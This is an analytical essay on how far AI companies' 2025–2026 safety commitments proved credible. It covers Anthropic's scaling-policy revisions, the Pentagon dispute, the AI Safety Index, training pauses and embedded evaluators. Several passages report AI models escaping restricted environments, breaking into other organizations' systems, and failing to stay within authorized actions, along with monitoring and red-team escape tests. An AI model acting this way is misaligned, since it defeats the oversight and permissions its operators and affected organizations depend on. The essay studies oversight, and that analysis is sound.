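In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modeling suggested that Opus 4 might help someone try to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. They included tighter security for the model's weights, and separate AI systems, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material.

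Anthropic's caution under uncertainty is the best evidence for its policy. A careless developer could have cited the same uncertainty to justify releasing the model without the safeguards.

The safeguards are weaker evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had added them at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", without giving figures. Part of the spending went on protecting the model's weights, which a company careless about safety would also do. The classifiers are more informative because blocking questions about biological weapons brings in little business, though they also protect the company from lawsuits and scandal.

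About a week before the launch, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The May 14 revision no longer required it to protect the weights against employees who already had access to the systems that process them. There may have been a good reason for this, since insiders are especially hard to stop. But when a company relaxes a rule just before it applies, outsiders have less reason to be impressed that the company complied.

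Anthropic also did not keep its 2023 promise about ASL-4. Its May 2025 policy described the capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but not the detailed tests for warning signs that it had said would come first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could also say that it had never confirmed that Opus 4 reached the ASL-3 threshold. It had followed the policy then in force, but people who remembered the original promise had to compare old versions of a long document to find out what had happened to that promise.

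### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
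- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- It might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organization RAND had described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition", along with the lack of effective regulation, in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported. Williams and Freund summarize the company's argument as a collective action problem: if Anthropic paused and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

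The ambiguity of the thresholds is a poor reason for dropping the promise to pause, since Anthropic had dealt with the same difficulty in 2025 by assuming the worst. The third reason is stronger. If the necessary safeguards don't exist, an unconditional promise could mean stopping for years, and few people would have believed that Anthropic would do that. But Anthropic wrote the promise for exactly this situation, in which its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It knew in 2023 that it would have competitors, but it seems to have misjudged how much help it would get from governments.

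Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Anthropic now recommends many of the stronger measures to the whole industry, and plans to adopt them itself only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In an appendix on commitments related to competitors, it also says it will try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

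Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The lower of the two old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and the written case is now a recommendation to the industry.

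In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as public but nonbinding. These commitments are installment costs. Williams and Freund value the reports for explaining why the company decided to go ahead with a model, but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in rare cases.

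A Risk Report is unlikely to have the effect a pause would have had. Williams and Freund call a pause a credible signal that might have pushed other companies and governments to act. If a company admitted in a report that the risk was too high but released the model anyway, people would be less alarmed than if it had paused.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

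A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong thought this understated the matter. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking them about the unwritten understanding that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier, which many of them denied. In almost every conversation, he wrote, they contrasted that vague promise with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

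This is one person's account, but Karnofsky's concession supports part of it. If employees used the policy to reassure people who already doubted an earlier assurance, the withdrawal is more damaging than the revision clause alone would suggest, because those people have now seen Anthropic retreat from the commitment that was supposed to be firm. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

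Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They compare three options Anthropic had once it thought it couldn't meet the higher standards alone. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that any extra risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, and say they had already thought a pause unlikely.

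Their argument is persuasive as advice to a company that has decided not to pause. But it doesn't show that the original promise worked as a signal, because the people it was meant to reassure wanted to know what Anthropic would do in just this situation. Anthropic did not break its written policy, since it changed the text by its own procedure. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company accountable. None of these people represents the outsiders who relied on the promise. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was at version 3.4.

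Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, and both it and OpenAI held up some training in the summer of 2026. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause at a certain threshold.

### OpenAI's rival clause and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could create new ones. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against theft, misuse and misbehavior by the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's measures include halting development.

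In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies, the adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

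A clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a less protected model makes some sense. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40%. People whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent less harm than before while still annoying legitimate customers. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. But if every careful company has such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to lower their safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

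OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect than the one Anthropic adopted six months earlier. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, which outsiders can see. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which helps because an unannounced adjustment would be a breach.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 version of its framework adds slightly lower alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. For each critical level, the company recommends a security level based on RAND's scale. It recommends security level 3 for a model that could speed up AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. Before release, an internal body reviews a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough.

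This is a careful way to decide how much protection a model needs, but it does little to bind the company. The company only recommends the security levels, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

| Framework | What follows when a model reaches a threshold | How the company can avoid stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Stronger safeguards, or a pause | An extreme emergency, or a revision of the policy |
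| Anthropic, February 2026 | At least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, and public reports on other risks | It no longer promises to stop |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards at High, with a halt to development among the measures at Critical | It can adjust its requirements after a rival's release, and its leaders can override its safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Recommended security and a reviewed safety case | It has not made clear who could order a halt |

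### Was there a race to the top?

Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage competitors to adopt similar ones, which it called a race to the top. In 2026 it counted this among the policy's successes, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind published in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in February 2025, just before the Seoul deadline. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and say many modeled theirs on it.

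Imitation is the most plausible explanation for OpenAI, but even there other explanations are possible. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, now called METR, with originating the responsible scaling framework that inspired its own, and OpenAI could have picked up the idea from the same source. Governments were also asking about such policies at the time, and the Bletchley Park summit took place between Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's.

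The Seoul deadline explains the frameworks published in February 2025 better than Anthropic's example does, since those companies had already had the example for 17 months. Anthropic may still deserve some indirect credit, because the Seoul commitments resembled its policy and a working example probably made it easier for officials to ask for them. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws covering such frameworks.

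Companies could also have adopted similar frameworks because doing so suited them all. A framework with self-chosen thresholds is easy to adopt and lets a company tell legislators that it is already managing the risks, so even a careless company would be happy to copy one. Rivals copying more demanding measures would be better evidence of a race to the top. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced classifiers similar to its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. This is stronger evidence than publishing a document, though every company also has reason to block such requests to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy was the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did, and Anthropic no longer makes that promise.

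Companies can also copy each other's retreats. Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI added its rival clause ten months before version 3.0, so version 3.0 can't have caused it, though Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 might have. Meta and Google DeepMind both published new versions in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's. But they were also preparing for new legal requirements, so the timing is weak evidence of a race to the bottom, just as OpenAI's three months are weak evidence of a race to the top.

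### The review of July 2026

On July 7, 2026, *Here & Now*, a radio program that WBUR produces with NPR, reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The segment, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026), was an interview with Ina Fried of Axios about the fourth edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the Index.

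The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts graded only the areas they knew well, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score.

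| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

News coverage focused on the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Reviewers also complained that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds and that few gave anyone independent the power to enforce them. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and xAI's doesn't say who makes release decisions.

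The grades are open to question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that the panel includes several prominent researchers with serious concerns about it, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. A different panel might well have graded more generously. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the seven disagreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- despite having no published framework, partly because they had signed other commitments.

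The finding about pause pledges depends much less on who the reviewers were. Anthropic announced its own withdrawal and OpenAI published its rival clause, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. For Google DeepMind and Meta, readers rely more on the reviewers' interpretation. "Quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic explained at length, but it better fits the changes before Claude Opus 4. The review graded what the companies had written and disclosed, and did not establish that any of the four had crossed a threshold and continued without the safeguards it had promised.

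None of the four seems to have answered the finding publicly, although Anthropic had given its reasons in February. Mistral, which came last, did respond, telling Axios that the Index penalized companies that let customers download and modify their models, because those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. That may excuse some of Mistral's low scores, but it doesn't explain why the company still hadn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer (carried by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

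Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and he took the five responses as a sign that the companies cared. But filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and all four companies that had weakened their pause pledges responded.

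## What did companies show by holding back at a price?

Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their written promises to stop, yet in 2026 both gave up money or time on particular occasions. These actions are better evidence than a policy document, as long as a careless company wouldn't have done the same for its own reasons. Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude is the strongest case by that standard, followed by its decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Outsiders can learn much less from OpenAI's training pauses, because the pauses followed accidents that would have made almost any company stop. Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November, followed no accident, but outsiders have little way of checking it.

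### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop these limits and threatened to cut it off and label it a supply chain risk if it didn't, but Amodei refused.

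Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On March 3, Hegseth barred the company's products from the supply chain for the department's contracts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). He used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and a similar provision in the part of federal law that governs the military. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the administration also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they couldn't do even unrelated business with the company.

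The direct loss was a contract worth up to $200 million, a small amount for a company that stock market investors valued at more than $1 trillion by the end of the year. The label could cost far more, because a contractor that has to keep Claude out of its military work may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. This loss is much harder to estimate.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the department could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her order permanently blocked the measures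 Anthropic challenged in that case.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under FASCSA by two votes to one. The majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that FASCSA, unlike the military provision, doesn't require one. According to Steptoe, the judges relied on two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had told officials that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

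The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court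 to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Would a careless company have refused?

OpenAI, which kept its business with the department, says its contracts contain nearly the same limits. In a July 8 statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company listed three uses that its contracts do not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

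This is OpenAI's own summary, and a contract's exact wording matters. But if it is roughly accurate, the department accepted such limits from a supplier, so the limits alone can't explain why it punished Anthropic. The appeals court's opinion suggests a likelier reason. The majority wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department reasonably feared the company would change the model to block tasks the department considered authorized. OpenAI's statement says companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone". OpenAI seems to have accepted less control than Anthropic over what happens when the two sides disagree about a limit.

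A receiver therefore learns little from a ban on surveillance in an AI company's contract, since both Anthropic and OpenAI report having one. The receiver learns more from Anthropic's willingness to lose the business to keep control over its limits, because a company that wanted the limits only for show could have accepted terms like OpenAI's.

Anthropic may also have had selfish reasons. It would have faced lawsuits and terrible publicity if Claude had helped a weapon kill the wrong people. A public stand on principle also helps with recruitment, which a careless company would want too. Zvi’s *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down.

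In February, however, those benefits were uncertain, while the threatened penalty was specific and came from a government with the power to impose it. Anthropic also kept refusing for at least nine months after the penalties began, when it could presumably have ended them by giving in. The refusal was therefore an installment cost, which grew after the loss in September. A company that didn't care about the two limits probably wouldn't have held out for so long.

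The refusal is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would handle a dangerous model. The company withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready in the same month that it refused Hegseth.

### Judges who believed Anthropic and ruled against it

The appeals court is an unusually clear example of a receiver that believed a signal but did not reward it. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It ruled for the department anyway, because the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier that means to enforce its limits is a bigger problem for a military customer than one that is bluffing.

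Others supported Anthropic. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that on October 20 the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. They may have held these views already, so it isn't clear that the dispute changed their minds. Three weeks later a think tank aligned with Trump took the department's side, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. It argued for excluding Anthropic by citing the company's own warnings about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, which Anthropic may have seen as a sign of responsibility.

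The administration was divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in early September that a senior defense official had restated the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Four days after the government won in the appeals court, Trump signed the White House Accord with Amodei and other executives. The White House evidently didn't consider Anthropic too dangerous to deal with, but the signing shows only that it was willing to cooperate and is weak evidence of what officials believed.

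OpenAI first published its three limits on February 28, days before Hegseth's determination, when it announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic's dispute was already in the news and may have encouraged OpenAI to spell out the limits, but OpenAI could equally have wanted to reassure its staff and customers. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

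### Claude Mythos Preview goes to selected partners

On April 7, five weeks after Hegseth's determination, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that a broad release would be irresponsible because the model was so good at finding ways into computer systems. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers built models with similar abilities.

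Amodei gives the best available estimate of what Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos. In October he wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of the company. Amodei had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and he gave no figure for lost revenue. But four months is a long time if, as he also says, the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

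The restriction was temporary. In June Anthropic launched two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November it had updated both to version 5.2. The launches were consistent with the restriction's stated purpose, which was to give defenders time, but they mean that the company gave up some months of sales and publicity rather than the whole value of the model.

A careless company might have restricted Mythos Preview too. If criminals had used the model to break into a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and demands for regulation while it was already fighting the government in court. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also attracts attention, which critics complained about when OpenAI held back GPT-2. Big technology companies are good customers, so giving them early access is hardly a loss. If Anthropic didn't have enough chips to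 serve a large new model to everyone, waiting would have cost it even less.

These reasons make the decision weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal, but they don't fully explain it. A company that cared only about lawsuits and headlines could have added some filters against hacking requests and launched in April, when its lead was largest. Anthropic also published a long system card with the announcement, so outside experts could judge whether the danger it described was plausible. A company only looking for an excuse would have had to invent or exaggerate test results.

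The early disclosure was an improvement on the first Claude, whose delay the public heard about only after it ended. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic had held Mythos back for about two months when it told the public, and would hold it back for roughly two more. Rivals and officials could therefore react while the company was still giving something up by waiting.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI models got out of restricted environments and sometimes entered other organizations' computer systems. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success.

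| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | After an incident or failed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL training | Several weeks for the training | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Yes |
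| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | No, according to Amodei |

OpenAI explained its first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It had first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so customers would hardly have noticed.

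OpenAI did publish one useful figure, an estimate that its new monitoring systems, which watch models for signs of unauthorized activity, use computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference (running a trained model) they monitor. This is an installment cost, meaning the company has to keep paying it over time. A company that tightened its rules only because the public was watching would be tempted to cut the monitoring once attention faded. If an outsider could confirm a year later that OpenAI was still paying for it, the monitoring would be better evidence of care than the two-week pause.

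OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post offers some support for this, since it gives a second reason for the measures, early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept many Astra jobs on hold until it had moved them to safer systems. But it stopped only part of the work on Astra, and the incident came first.

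OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and it resumed 11 days later, on October 1, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI says it fixed before resuming. The company announced all this only on October 23, about three weeks after the pause ended.

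On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The paper described a full safety case as an aspiration, so OpenAI didn't break a promise by restarting three days later. Publishing the documentation for its own restart would have been a good way to show it was serious.

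On the same day, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. The lost sales could be considerable, though OpenAI still had other recent models to sell. Even a careless company would hesitate to launch this model, because businesses let such models act on their computer systems and would have good reason to sue if one did things they hadn't permitted. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch than that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit.

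Anthropic's summer pause has the same weakness. In an August 31 post, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL training for several weeks. Some of its models had broken into other organizations during misconfigured tests, so carrying on would have risked further break-ins and lawsuits.

### Why a pause after an accident tells receivers less

After an accident, a careless company has many of the same reasons to stop as a careful one. Its lawyers want to limit the damage, customers ask whether their data is safe, and regulators may be deciding whether to investigate. Its engineers also need time to repair broken systems.

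Suppose again that a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a firm is committed to safety. After a serious accident, 95% of committed firms and 80% of uncommitted ones would pause, so a pause should raise the regulator's estimate only to 44%. Without an accident, perhaps half of committed firms would pause to improve their safeguards, but only 5% of uncommitted firms would. A pause should then raise the estimate from 40% to 87%.

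The accident is also evidence of whether the firm is committed. If uncommitted firms are twice as likely to have one, news of it should lower the regulator's estimate from 40% to 25%. Pausing training afterward raises it only to about 28%, so the firm is still less trusted than before the accident. If the firm carried on training instead, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

The real response to OpenAI's pauses is at least consistent with this. California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices on November 16, after it had paused twice and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

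A forced pause can still be informative if it lasts longer than the repairs require. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's 11-day pause was longer or shorter than that without knowing how much work there was to do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

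### Anthropic's delay without an accident

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes the purpose as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Amodei said the decision was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

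Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It is also holding back the general release of some newer models.

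Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. Anthropic could lose less than this if it used the idle chips for other work, or if it can catch up later in the training.

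Self-interest explains part of the delay, since a careless company might also have waited to secure its model weights. But such a company would have had less reason to move its best engineers from making models more capable to making them better behaved. The staff moves are also harder to fake, because more than 100 people know whether they changed jobs.

Critics suspect that the share price mattered more. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower industry while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader would gain if everyone slowed down together, so this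 criticism applies more to Amodei's proposals for the whole industry than to a delay Anthropic takes alone, which gives its rivals time to catch up. Still, a leader can withstand such a delay more easily than a struggling company can.

The blog Tech Trenches raises the sharper objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It also found that Anthropic had already reported the delay in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, where it wrote that it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic disclosed this to investors as a risk before the listing, and afterwards Amodei presented it to everyone as responsible leadership.

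This discovery makes the delay more believable. A company can be sued for a false statement in its prospectus, so it has a reason not to invent a delay, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed. The order of events also suggests that Anthropic didn't delay in order to sell its shares. A firm that cared only about the sale would have preferred to tell investors that its next model was on schedule, although it would also have wanted to avoid a theft or an accident just before the listing. The listing is a better explanation for the timing of the publicity than for the delay.

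Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds were also about to buy the stock, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks earlier, so it still had new products to sell.

It is too early to know whether competitors will slow down in response. If an assessor with access to Anthropic's training schedule reported the dates, outsiders could confirm whether the company waits until January.

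## Did the labs let outside evaluators in as promised?

Independent evaluators could check a claim like the January start date. Amodei had already committed Anthropic, on September 12, 2026, to having such evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. By late November Anthropic had given six people from the nonprofit METR roughly the access it had promised. OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, but on much narrower terms than Altman's promise implied.

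These two commitments are the closest to a matched comparison of any pair of AI commitments. Two rivals under the same government made nearly the same promise on the same day, then agreed on terms with the same evaluator. The match isn't exact, because Amodei made the proposal and had presumably prepared for it, while Altman was responding to a competitor. OpenAI was also still dealing with the aftermath of its agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July.

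### What the two companies promised

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wanted the leading companies to embed outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

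Outsiders had tested AI models for years, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that they often got limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An embedded evaluator should see much more. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

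Employee-like access, taken literally, would let an evaluator read an internal message about a failed safety test, ask the engineer who wrote it what happened, and check the answer against the training code. An evaluator who can do only one of these has to rely on what the company says about the rest.

Anthropic conceded in the same post that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report their findings or who should pay them. That left each company largely free to decide what its promise meant, so the terms it later agreed to are better evidence of its intentions than the promise itself.

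### Anthropic picks a business partner, then METR

On September 18 Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which included attacking models to expose flaws, checking whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

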